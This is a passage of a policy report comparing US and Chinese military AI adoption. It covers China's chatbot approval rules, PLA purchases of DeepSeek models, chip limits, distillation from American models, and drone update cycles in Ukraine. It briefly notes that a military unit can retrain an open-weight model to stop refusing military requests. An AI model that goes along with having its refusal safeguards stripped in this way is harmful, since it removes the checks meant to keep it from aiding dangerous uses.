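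A technical document from early 2024, which later became a national standard, sets out the tests. The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and stolen trade secrets. People check a sample of the model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

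Most of these tests concern political control and consumer protection. They have little to do with whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a main concern of American safety frameworks. Still, political tests take up developers' time, as safety tests do.

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms give regulators 30 working days to process a complete filing. The chatbot assessment has no published deadline, and companies generally allow several months for it. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months later. Baidu had to wait partly because the rules did not exist yet. The process has since become routine, and the regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

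According to public figures, outside testers have had at most four weeks with each American model since 2025, and the US government's early access to new models is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days. A Chinese company therefore probably waits longer for permission to release its first chatbot than an American company waits for tests. Later versions seem to take less time, because a company with a registered service doesn't appear to repeat the whole process for every upgrade. It is less clear what the measures require of a company that only publishes an open-weight model, whose trained numbers anyone can download and run.

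None of this applies to a military network. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, and China's Data Security Law leaves the rules for military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The filing system can delay a Chinese developer's public launch, but a PLA unit doesn't have to wait for the filing.

### Companies' own commitments

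Chinese developers have made safety promises too. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance, covering areas including red-teaming and data security. Zhipu, a large developer in Beijing, had already signed international commitments in Seoul that May. The signatories promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model.

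These promises are voluntary, and no outside body enforces them. American companies' promises are also mostly voluntary, but some have led to long, well-documented work, such as Anthropic's uplift trials. American developers are probably more constrained by the safety testing they impose on themselves. Those tests take days or weeks, so the difference for an ordinary release can't be much more than that.

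Chinese vendors' terms have restricted the PLA even less than Anthropic's restricted the Pentagon. DeepSeek's licence for its early models, up to the first version of V3 in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later, it released its reasoning model R1 under a standard open-source licence without that ban. There is no sign that the earlier ban stopped the PLA from using DeepSeek's models, and a Chinese company would struggle to sue the army over a licence.

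### Chips

Computing power limits Chinese developers more than any safety rule does. American experts think China is months behind in leading models but several years behind in making the advanced chips that train and run them, according to a New York Times report relayed by Hindustan Times. A chip shortage, unlike release tests, adds to the delay with each new model.

China's government has added to the problem by pressing companies to use domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its next model, R2, after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. In late October, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* still described R2 as long-awaited. If the newspaper's account is right, this pressure delayed a leading Chinese developer longer than any recorded release test has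 delayed an American one since 2025.

The PLA needs far fewer chips than the developers, since running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. It wanted to use DeepSeek and Qwen (Alibaba's model family) for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. McFaul and Bresnick report the request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026.

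Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The requests show that some units still want them, though many other notices require domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell how many American chips the PLA uses. They argue for tighter export controls, but their evidence supports controls more strongly as a way to limit AI training than military use, because restricting tens of thousands of chips can slow a developer, while it is much harder to keep sixteen from reaching a laboratory.

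### Who sells AI to the PLA

The PLA publishes notices of some of its purchases, mainly to attract companies that have never worked with it. These notices are the best public evidence on how it buys AI. Most of the systematic work on them comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work.

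Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, almost three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", the study's term for firms that don't report any state ownership. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total value where published | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
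| State-owned enterprises | Fewer than 764 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

The private firms won the most contracts, but the state-owned arms companies received more than twice as much money from theirs. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts, while the most successful private firm, iFlytek Digital, won 20. Newcomers can evidently sell to the PLA, but the large contracts mostly go to established suppliers. Critics say much the same of the Pentagon.

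All three types of supplier won a little over 60% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for. These similar rates are not reliable evidence of fairly open competition, because each notice lists only the three best bids and so leaves out small firms that lost badly.

The 2,090 notices that list a price total only $535.5 million over two years, less than the combined $600 million ceiling of the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This doesn't show that the PLA spends less on AI than the Pentagon, because the PLA's classified contracts are missing and the Pentagon may not spend up to the ceiling. The notices mostly describe experiments. The number of awards grew by about a fifth, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

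In a second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years and closely read those about command, intelligence and targeting. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted software to predict how political events abroad would develop. None of the requests was for a major weapon system.

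Many of these requests gave contractors only three to six months from signing to finish the work. Probasco and colleagues read the short deadlines as a sign that the PLA wants to find out quickly what works. They also point out a barrier in many requests, which accept only companies that have operated for at least three years. Not every request can have this rule, because the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023, but the rule shuts out some start-ups of the kind that the Pentagon has a special office to attract.

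Those three to six months aren't directly comparable with the 14 months that ChatGPT took to get from contract to GenAI.mil. The PLA figure is the deadline a buyer sets for a small project, and public records don't show how often contractors meet it. The American figure is the time it actually took to deploy a service for three million people. Probasco and colleagues say the requests don't show whether anyone adopted the results. Other researchers would have trouble checking the details, because the documents are no longer online and the study leaves out references to individual requests.

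### DeepSeek on military networks

In October 2024, the PLA sought Zhipu's commercial GLM language models for a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The request came more than a year before GenAI.mil opened, but it does not show that the PLA had a working system.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. By March a military unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a closed network for practising attacks and defence) that could work with DeepSeek and other large models. The unit's list of functions included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick found that others have wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles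 and for propaganda.

Counts of PLA tenders that mention DeepSeek vary by source. Reuters saw a dozen in 2025, and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, counted dozens of such documents within six months. Reuters couldn't verify all of the tenders Jamestown had seen, according to BusinessWorld's version of the story.

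A joint investigation by two Republican-led House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) added newer examples in November. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. The committees also cited a 10 July notice for a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The Anhui request used the same phrases, so the two notices may belong to one project, and adding up the counts from different studies could count it twice.

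The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. From these visits they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had some kind of direct link. They did not say what the visitors discussed or identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

There is some evidence of actual use, most of it far from combat. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA hospital had approved a version of R1 for its own systems, within about two months of the model's release. The Pentagon has not adopted a publicly released chatbot that quickly, but the speed is roughly what one would expect from a hospital that can download a free model and run it on its own servers. In February 2025 the arms maker Norinco demonstrated a vehicle that it said ran on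 DeepSeek, but a company's demonstration is weak evidence of what soldiers have.

Open-weight models do remove one constraint. Once a military unit has copied DeepSeek's weights, the company can't switch the model off, see how the unit uses it, or enforce a policy on it. The D.C. Circuit's judges worried that Claude might refuse military requests, but a unit can retrain an open-weight model not to refuse them. The unit or its contractor must, however, handle the integration, security and updates that a vendor such as OpenAI handles for the Pentagon.

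The United States could have the same freedom by using an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, which would be just as hard to withdraw from the Pentagon's servers. But the House committees concluded that no American open-weight model competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. An American commander who wants the best model has to buy a closed one, either on the vendor's terms or on terms the Pentagon can extract.

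Closed models are more secret than open ones, but China's military has partly got around this through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that PLA-linked researchers widely use distillation from American models. In one case, described in NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, a PLA intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code. The unit then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use inside military networks.

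The unit's researchers wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. The PLA evidently faces the same problem that accreditation of American networks exists to solve. The researchers' solution was odd because it apparently meant first showing sensitive code to an American company's model. Either the code wasn't formally classified or the rules were looser than the paper suggests.

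American safety reviews may also burden American companies more than Chinese ones. Open models are exempt from the US government's review of new models, according to Hindustan Times, and many of the leading Chinese models are open. Executives have complained that this puts American companies at a disadvantage. They have a point about commercial competition, but the exemption has little bearing on the PLA, which would not submit its models for US review anyway.

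### What Chinese military authors complain about

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. He concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles, 20 of them by authors affiliated with the PLA or its academies. Most of the authors believed the United States was ahead. One group at Tsinghua University wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought was probably an exaggeration.

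Data was a large part of the problem. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exists only on paper, so other units can't train their systems on it. This resembles the US Air Force's backlog of 140 million pages. Other authors wrote that services and platforms couldn't easily share data, or that the PLA didn't keep track of what data it had.

China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, a problem it can't fix by reorganising. Its combat data comes mostly from exercises and simulations, and several authors doubted that a system trained on those would work in a real war. US Central Command, by contrast, ran thousands of targets through an AI-assisted system during its 2026 campaign in Iran. If the American military kept records from that campaign and checks them, it can see how its software performs in combat.

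The authors also didn't trust the systems much. They worried about models that can't explain their recommendations, fail when conditions change, or make errors on inputs an enemy has designed to mislead them. Some feared that such failures could start or escalate a war. Others argued that soldiers won't use a system they don't trust. Kane and Chaudhry make the same argument about hurried testing in the United States.

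Several authors thought testing was one of China's weaknesses. They said it was expensive and lacked common standards, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. They generally wanted more testing. Some argued for testing each component alone and then as part of the larger system, so that a drone would have to pass by itself and then with its swarm.

The PLA has formal requirements for testing new equipment, so it does not simply field whatever its engineers build. Regulations in force since February 2022 require performance tests, operational tests and further assessment once the equipment is in service. It isn't public how long those stages take, how often commanders skip them, or whether they apply to a chatbot that an office downloads.

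Bresnick's evidence has clear limits. The articles end in December 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, and many authors had no access to the PLA's most advanced work. Some may have exaggerated a weakness to win funding for their field, while censorship would have discouraged others from mentioning one. Language models have also eased part of the data problem, because a model trained on the public internet can summarise a report without being trained on combat data. They help much less with recognising submarines from sonar, for which the PLA still needs its own data.

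His study also left out command and party control, which may matter more than the technical barriers. PLA units have a commander and a political commissar, who share responsibility under the unit's party committee. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick suggested that the PLA's centralised decision-making could keep it from making good use of AI that supports decisions. A tool that gives a junior officer a better picture of the battle in ten seconds saves little time if the officer must then wait an hour for permission to act.

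Centralisation could also speed up adoption if the leadership decides it wants a system used everywhere. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in decision aids because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgement. That distrust gives the leadership an unusually strong reason to buy these systems, but it also makes officers unusually likely to fear that the systems are there to check up on them. Outsiders can't tell how these pressures balance out.

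Officials who buy equipment for the PLA also face political risk. In July 2023 its equipment department invited the public to report corruption in procurement going back to October 2017. In June 2024 the party expelled Li Shangfu, who had headed the department before becoming defence minister. Officials who saw this may well prefer to buy from familiar state-owned suppliers and to have every approval signed. That would fit with established firms winning the largest contracts, although there are plenty of other reasons to choose them.

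### How far behind are Chinese models?

The American experts cited by Hindustan Times estimate that China is about six months or less behind in the most advanced models. The estimate depends a good deal on the test. The usual measure is the number of months between the first leading model reaching a given score on a benchmark and a rival's model doing the same. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores 4.3 months later.

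Applied to 17 benchmarks in 2026, this method puts open models four to six months behind the closed frontier on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open models barely changes the recent figures. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer gap is probably more accurate. But private tests can also be biased. The people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is.

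A gap of this kind also compares the models at their best moment, the day someone tests them. It doesn't reveal whether anyone in uniform has either one. For that, the gap has to go into the sum from the start of the report. Suppose China's best model is G months behind, the American military takes A months to get a newly finished model into use, and the PLA takes C months. Chinese troops then have the newer capability only if

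**G + C < A.**

If Chinese models are six months behind American ones and the US military takes 14 months to adopt a model, as it did with ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the PLA comes out ahead if it adopts Chinese models in less than eight months. If Chinese models are nine months behind, it has to adopt them in less than five. If US adoption takes five months, about as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet took to reach Palantir's classified platform, and Chinese models are six months behind, the PLA can't come out ahead even by adopting them the day they are finished.

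The procurement records allow a rough guess at C. The Anhui unit published its request about two months after R1 came out. If a contractor takes three to six months to deliver, C is five to eight months. This assumes that the PLA signs the contract at once, the contractor delivers on time and the unit starts using the product immediately, all of which favor the PLA. Even so, a Chinese unit could plausibly be level with or slightly ahead of an American office worker using GenAI.mil, and behind an American analyst using Palantir's platform.

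This is the strongest case for the proponents' worry. If China fields newer capability anywhere, it will most likely be where the Pentagon takes more than a year, and the Pentagon has shown on its classified networks that it doesn't need that long. Making a developer's one-week test longer or shorter hardly changes the result.

### Russia

Having few rules on AI development has not been enough to give Russia a model near the frontier. In 2025 it had no general AI law and no equivalent of China's filing system for chatbots, but it lacks chips, money and people. Western export controls cut off its legal supply of advanced processors after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that December its digital minister said about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left and not come back.

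Russian developers now rely on Chinese models. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, built its YandexGPT 5 Pro in 2025 on the weights of an Alibaba Qwen model. Russia's army has nonetheless adapted drones and electronic warfare quickly in Ukraine, more because it fights every day than because of the quality of its language models. A country with few checks can evidently still have weak AI, and a military can adapt quickly with technology well behind the frontier.

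### Comparing the two armed forces

Public evidence suggests that the US military is ahead of China's in using AI, though less is known about Chinese use. US Central Command has used a frontier model to plan strikes in a war, and about 1.7 million Pentagon staff have tried GenAI.mil. Nothing comparable is public about the PLA. Its requests show that it wants AI for almost everything, and soon, and a few reports show it using open-weight models for routine work.

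The PLA doesn't publish much of the information needed to compare its speed with the US military's, including how long its security approvals take, how many projects fail their tests, and how many people use a system a year after delivery. On some of these measures, it may do no better than the United States. A PLA office could have downloaded DeepSeek in a week and then waited a year for permission to connect it to anything, and the delay would not appear in any procurement notice.

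American delays are easier to find than Chinese ones. Congress's auditors report on late programmes, judges publish the Pentagon's internal memos, and officials complain to reporters that Claude works better for them at home. People therefore tend to compare the Pentagon's results with the PLA's plans. The Chinese authors in Bresnick's study looked at American military tests and worried that the United States was pulling ahead.

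## Does a shorter update cycle give a military an advantage?

The difference in how quickly American and Chinese forces adopt AI matters only if newer software makes a force stronger. In the Department of War memo of January 2026, Hegseth assumed that it does. He told the Pentagon to "weaponize learning speed", and one of his showcase projects, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. The war in Ukraine supports this assumption for small drones, which both sides have to update every few weeks. Faster updates help less with most other systems and are dangerous for a few.

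### How rounds of use add up

A force learns by using a system, as soldiers find out what fails and developers fix it in the next version. If each round improves the system by an amount g and takes c months, the system improves by g / c a month. With equal gains per round, a force on a one-month cycle improves three times as fast as one on a three-month cycle. The slower force keeps pace if it gains three times as much per round, for instance because it tests each version properly. If a team sends out an update before anyone has reported on the last one, it shortens its cycle but learns nothing from that round.

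Copying puts a ceiling on the lead. If the enemy copies every improvement L months after it appears, the faster force can never be further ahead than

**(g / c) × L,**

which is what it gains in L months. A force that makes two improvements a month, against an enemy that copies each one after two months, is at most four improvements ahead, even after years of war.

Enemies also try to undo improvements. Suppose the enemy takes E weeks to find a way of jamming each new version of a drone, and the drone's makers then take U weeks to get round the jamming. The share of the time that the drone works is

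**E / (E + U).**

If E is eight weeks (an invented figure) and the makers need half a year, the drone works 24% of the time. If they need three weeks, it works 73% of the time. Cutting three weeks to two raises the share only to 80%, so most of the benefit comes from moving from months to weeks.

This formula suits a radio link, which a new jammer can make useless overnight, but not a language model that summarises reports. No enemy is disrupting the summaries, so a year-old model does the job as well as it did a year ago, and the unit loses only the extra quality a newer model would bring.

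### What delay costs in index points

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how quickly an older model falls behind. The index combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, according to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 points a month.

A military that buys frontier models but needs 12 months to put them to use would field models about 14 points below the current best. If a rival's developers were four months behind the frontier but its military adopted each model in one month, it would field models a total of five months behind, or about 6 points below the best (14 × 5/12). The rival's faster adoption would outweigh its developers' lag and give its soldiers a model 8 points better.

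The first force catches up if it cuts its adoption lag to five months, and takes the lead if it cuts the lag further. This break-even point depends only on the lengths of time involved. The rate of 14 points a year determines how far each month of delay sets a force back. At that rate, a week of outside testing at the developer sets the force back about 0.3 points if the release has to wait for it.

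Four months is a realistic gap on this index. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. The first model to beat that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a little over four months earlier. On tests with private questions, Chinese open models have been as much as ten months behind. A ten-month gap would make the break-even lag 11 months, so a force with a 12-month lag would trail its rival by only about one point.

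Index points don't measure combat power, though. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning one model 130 points and another 150, so the gap between 150 and 160 points doesn't correspond to any definite percentage improvement. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3 is five points wide, or about four months of frontier progress.

The value of 8 points also depends on the task. A unit that translates radio intercepts may gain nothing if its old model already translates well, while a unit looking for flaws in enemy software might find none with the old model and dozens with the new one. No benchmark in the index measures whether a headquarters has given the model current data or whether its staff know when to ignore the answer.

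### Update times in Ukraine

The best evidence on update cycles comes from weapons that make little use of frontier models. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles, often straight into the target. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, cites estimates that drones now cause about 80% of battlefield casualties in the war in Ukraine. She interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, and found that the two sides were adapting to each other within weeks.

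Much of the contest is over radio frequencies. In 2023 most FPV drones used two frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Changing a drone's frequency is cheap, but an army needs many more jammers to cover the whole range, and Molloy reports that coverage along the front still has gaps. This difference in cost let drone makers keep their advantage for a long time.

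One Russian group updated its drone software monthly or every two weeks, drawing on reports from the front about which version worked best in which area. The group started out collecting donations for military units, and in 2024 it began modifying ELRS, an open-source program for a drone's radio link. It had reached version 5.2 by August 2024 and released the tenth version almost a year later, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How Software Modifications Affects Drone Warfare*.

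Several of the changes were meant to stop Ukrainian operators from faking the pilot's control signal, which they had used to switch off a drone's motors in mid-air or flip the drone over so that it crashed. The Russian programmers changed how the radio hops between frequencies, which made the signal harder to fake, and removed the ability to switch off the motors in flight. As a result, Russian pilots couldn't stop their own drones' motors once they had armed them, and some people got hurt. The programmers may have knowingly accepted that risk, but a day's trial with one drone would have revealed it.

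Ukrainian developers modified the same open-source programs. Their versions show the pilot when someone is jamming the drone and can switch channels automatically. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* found these versions remarkably resistant to Russian jamming. The Russians were better at drowning out signals with noise than at faking them.

The analyst Samuel Bendett put the update cycle for drones and the defences against them together at two weeks to three months on both sides, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that a few months is typical and a few weeks is possible. None of these accounts describes a cycle close to the hours that Hegseth wants from Open Arsenal.

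### How soldiers and developers exchange feedback

Ukraine's short cycles depend on soldiers being able to talk directly to the people who make their drones. *User Innovation in Military Drone Development* (Berthelsen and Hartmann, 2026) describes how this works, based on press coverage and industry reports. Conscription put engineers and programmers into front-line units. The army set up workshops close behind these units, where soldiers can get technical help with an idea. Manufacturers join the soldiers' online groups, place their own staff in units, and hire former drone operators.

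Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine built the defense industry of the future while fighting for survival* reports a survey in which 88% of defence technology firms sold directly to military units, while 64% had government contracts. Most drone developers also send technicians to the front to collect information and upgrade drones there, according to Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*. Brave1 Market, an online marketplace, connects manufacturers with test units and the defence ministry. Olsen, Hillion and Smith (2026) say in *Closing the Loop* that the competition it creates gets an updated product to soldiers two to four weeks after they give feedback.

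Olsen and colleagues wanted to know why the US Army can't do this. They studied the 173rd Airborne Brigade, which is based in Italy and experiments with small drones. Its operators said their standard reconnaissance drone lost its connection at less than two kilometres and that the controller took ten minutes to start. One operator told the researchers that nobody had ever asked for his opinion of the system.

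Complaints about a faulty product became reports of a training problem as they went up the chain of command. Nobody analysed the flight data that the drones recorded on every mission. Different companies make the drone and its controller, and their software updates often don't match. The brigade relied on one retired warrant officer, now a contractor, to sort this out through former colleagues at both firms.

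Approvals added further delay. Olsen and colleagues estimate that they take up 60% of the time between the decision to buy a drone and its deployment, and that European host countries' own rules can add nine months or more. When Hegseth gave units more power to buy drones themselves, the brigade's innovation team repeatedly sent his memo up the chain of command, but officials turned it down because they either didn't know the policy or wouldn't apply it.

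This is some of the most direct evidence that approvals slow the military down. But it comes from a single brigade, and Olsen, who used to serve there, runs a company that makes planning software for front-line units. Cutting the approvals would get the drone to operators sooner, but they would still have nobody to tell when it crashed.

Frontier models on classified networks have a similar gap. Anthropic can't see how the military uses the copies of Claude it has handed over, so it can't use the model's mistakes there to improve the next version unless someone carries the information out. Developers learn much more from their commercial customers. A unit can still make weekly improvements to what surrounds the model, such as its instructions and its connections to data. The Army team that built the cyber agent at Fort Campbell did this without needing a new model.

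### How long an advantage lasts

Fibre-optic drones show how copying and production can cancel an early lead. These drones unwind a thin cable as they fly, so there is no radio signal to jam. They were a novelty in 2024, but by 2025 Russia was making at least 6,000 a month of one model alone, according to Euronews (2026). Martins argues in *The successes and failures of the Ukrainian drone industry* that Russia now dominates the long-range version, partly because the cable mechanism in Ukrainian models often breaks. His article is an opinion piece, but it identifies a real weakness of rapid innovation, since Ukrainian firms could invent quickly but took longer to make a reliable spool in large numbers.

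In August 2025 Russia seemed to be adapting more successfully than Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) found that new Russian drones and tactics were helping Russian troops advance on important towns. The drones could hit targets some way behind the front, where supplies and reinforcements move.

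Russia lost part of that advantage on 1 February 2026, when SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The block weakened Russia's ability to find and hit distant supply routes, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Russia began looking for substitutes, including drones that relay signals to one another. SpaceX's decision hurt Russia's campaign more than several rounds of Ukrainian jamming had, which is relevant to the Pentagon's concern about depending on vendors.

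The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* credits Ukraine's rapid innovation with turning the war back in its favour. That may be right, but both armies update quickly, so the war is a poor test of how much advantage a fast force would have over a slow one. It does show that two fast forces can take turns being ahead, for months at a time.

Ukraine's drone production also rose, from about 5,000 in 2022 to 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Valery Borovyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, attributed rising success rates more to these numbers than to greater precision, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. He thought each FPV drone was becoming less effective as Russian jamming improved. If he is right, the updates were slowing this decline rather than putting Ukraine further ahead, which is still valuable. LSE IDEAS (2026) relays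 an estimate that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability.

Published accounts also overrepresent successful innovations. Berthelsen and Hartmann warn that journalists rarely hear about ideas that failed, and that Ukraine's army has good reason to show visitors its successes. In the Russian case, programmers built at least 25 versions of the drone software, but only about four received regular updates in 2025, presumably because users flew the others and found them worse.

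### Why breadth may matter more

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory of who gains from new ways of fighting. A country needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. When an innovation is cheap and requires little reorganisation, it spreads quickly and the first user soon loses its advantage. Rivals may own the same equipment for years without using it well if it requires deep reorganisation.

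Aircraft carriers fit the theory well. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, four years before the first American and Japanese carriers entered service. But the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades and gave them low priority. Britain began the Second World War with a biplane as its main carrier strike aircraft.

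The Royal Navy used those biplanes well, sending 21 of them to cripple Italian battleships at Taranto in November 1940. A year later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with about 350 aircraft from six carriers. Japan and the United States had started later but had learned to use carriers in groups as their main striking force. Britain also had less money and expected to fight in narrower seas, so poor organisation explains only some of the difference.

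In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many kinds of equipment possible but were not weapons themselves. Because private companies develop most AI, he thought its military uses could spread fast and leave the first user with little advantage, although he did not rule out the opposite. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects first-mover advantages to be limited in most areas where militaries apply AI, and adds that using AI well could require considerable organisational change.

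In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI to electricity. They argue that general-purpose technologies like these strengthen armed forces through many separate innovations, after a long delay, and often indirectly, by making the economy more productive. Electric motors didn't supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920, almost four decades after the first power stations opened. On this view, a military benefits much more from its connection to a strong AI industry than from getting each model a few months earlier.

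A military can gain more by spreading an older tool widely than by giving a few units frequent updates. Suppose one army gives its best units, 5% of the force, a new tool every month, and they double their output. Another army keeps last year's tool but trains 60% of its units to use it, and each of those units produces 20% more. The first army's total output rises by 5% and the second's by 12%. Kane and Chaudhry fear that the Pentagon is becoming like the first army, with adoption confined to a few enthusiastic offices.

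Very short cycles can also hinder wide adoption, because every new version requires people to relearn something. Ukraine tolerates units with different equipment and habits, but Berthelsen and Hartmann doubt that countries that depend on fighting alongside allies could accept as much variety. An army can update every month and still learn very little if it doesn't measure results and share lessons between units. The Cipher Brief's *Drone Wars* complains that nobody in the American effort against enemy drones systematically measures whether the defences work or makes sure that one unit's discoveries reach the others.

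The argument for breadth describes change over decades, which is a weakness because a war can be much shorter. The 2026 campaign against Iran lasted 38 days and included 13,000 strikes, according to Pentagon data that Kane and Chaudhry cite. A force can't reorganise in that time, so it fights with whatever it has when the war starts. The long-run pattern doesn't help it if its enemy has just fielded something better. Ding and Dafoe's history would also be a poor guide if AI progress sped up as sharply as Aschenbrenner expects.

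Speed and breadth seem to go together in Ukraine. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, thinks the deepest change is how the army combines drones, sensors, electronic warfare and human command into one network. Ukraine also created a separate branch of its forces for uncrewed systems and new military specialities for the people who run them. These are the organisational changes Horowitz's theory requires, and Ukraine made them quickly because it was fighting for survival.

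### Which systems to update quickly

A shorter update cycle is most likely to help with small drones. They cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, the enemy changes its defences all the time, and a military usually loses only a few drones to a bad update. Developers also get plenty of data. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy. If a developer installs new software on 1% of them, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights will show up about twice in the first month.

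Olsen and colleagues want a separate, faster route for this kind of equipment. They would keep the slow process for tanks, fighter jets and submarines, which cost millions or billions of dollars and stay in service for decades. A design mistake in a submarine is expensive to correct and can't be undone by reverting to an earlier version.

Planning tools suit quick updates too, as long as people check the results and can return to the previous version. Military planners can run the old and new versions on the same problem, or on past cases with known answers, and compare the results before relying on the new version.

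Cyber defence needs speed because attackers can use a newly discovered flaw within hours, but a careless update can disable the computers it is meant to protect. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Sending each update to a small group of machines first would have delayed the full release by an hour or two and limited the damage.

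It is harder to judge whether shorter update cycles give an advantage in air defence. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area had lost track of the missile because of a small clock error that grew the longer the system ran. The Army had already written a correction, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the next day. A faster update would probably have saved those soldiers.

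But the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 show the opposite danger. Batteries fire too rarely for field use to reveal such errors in time. The military can send out a correction for a known fault, or data on a new enemy missile, within days, but it should spend much longer testing any change to the rules for deciding what to shoot at. The cheap interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against other drones are an exception, because they are closer to FPV drones in cost and frequency of use.

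Nuclear command systems have the least to gain from quick updates. No country has ever used one in a nuclear exchange, so operators can't learn from experience whether a new version is better, and a false warning could start a war. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile launch because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. NORAD then built a separate site so that staff wouldn't have to test software on the live system.

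## What do formal models of AI races show?

According to the racing argument, caution is pointless because a less careful rival will go ahead anyway. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this claim with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They specify who is racing, what the winner gains and how precautions affect speed, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no side would want to change on its own.

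Researchers can use formal models of AI races to find out which assumptions lead to reckless racing and which lead to restraint, but not to learn how dangerous AI is or how long a safety test takes. The models described here deal almost entirely with how fast developers make AI more capable. None includes a military that has to approve, test and adopt the AI.

### Trading safety for speed

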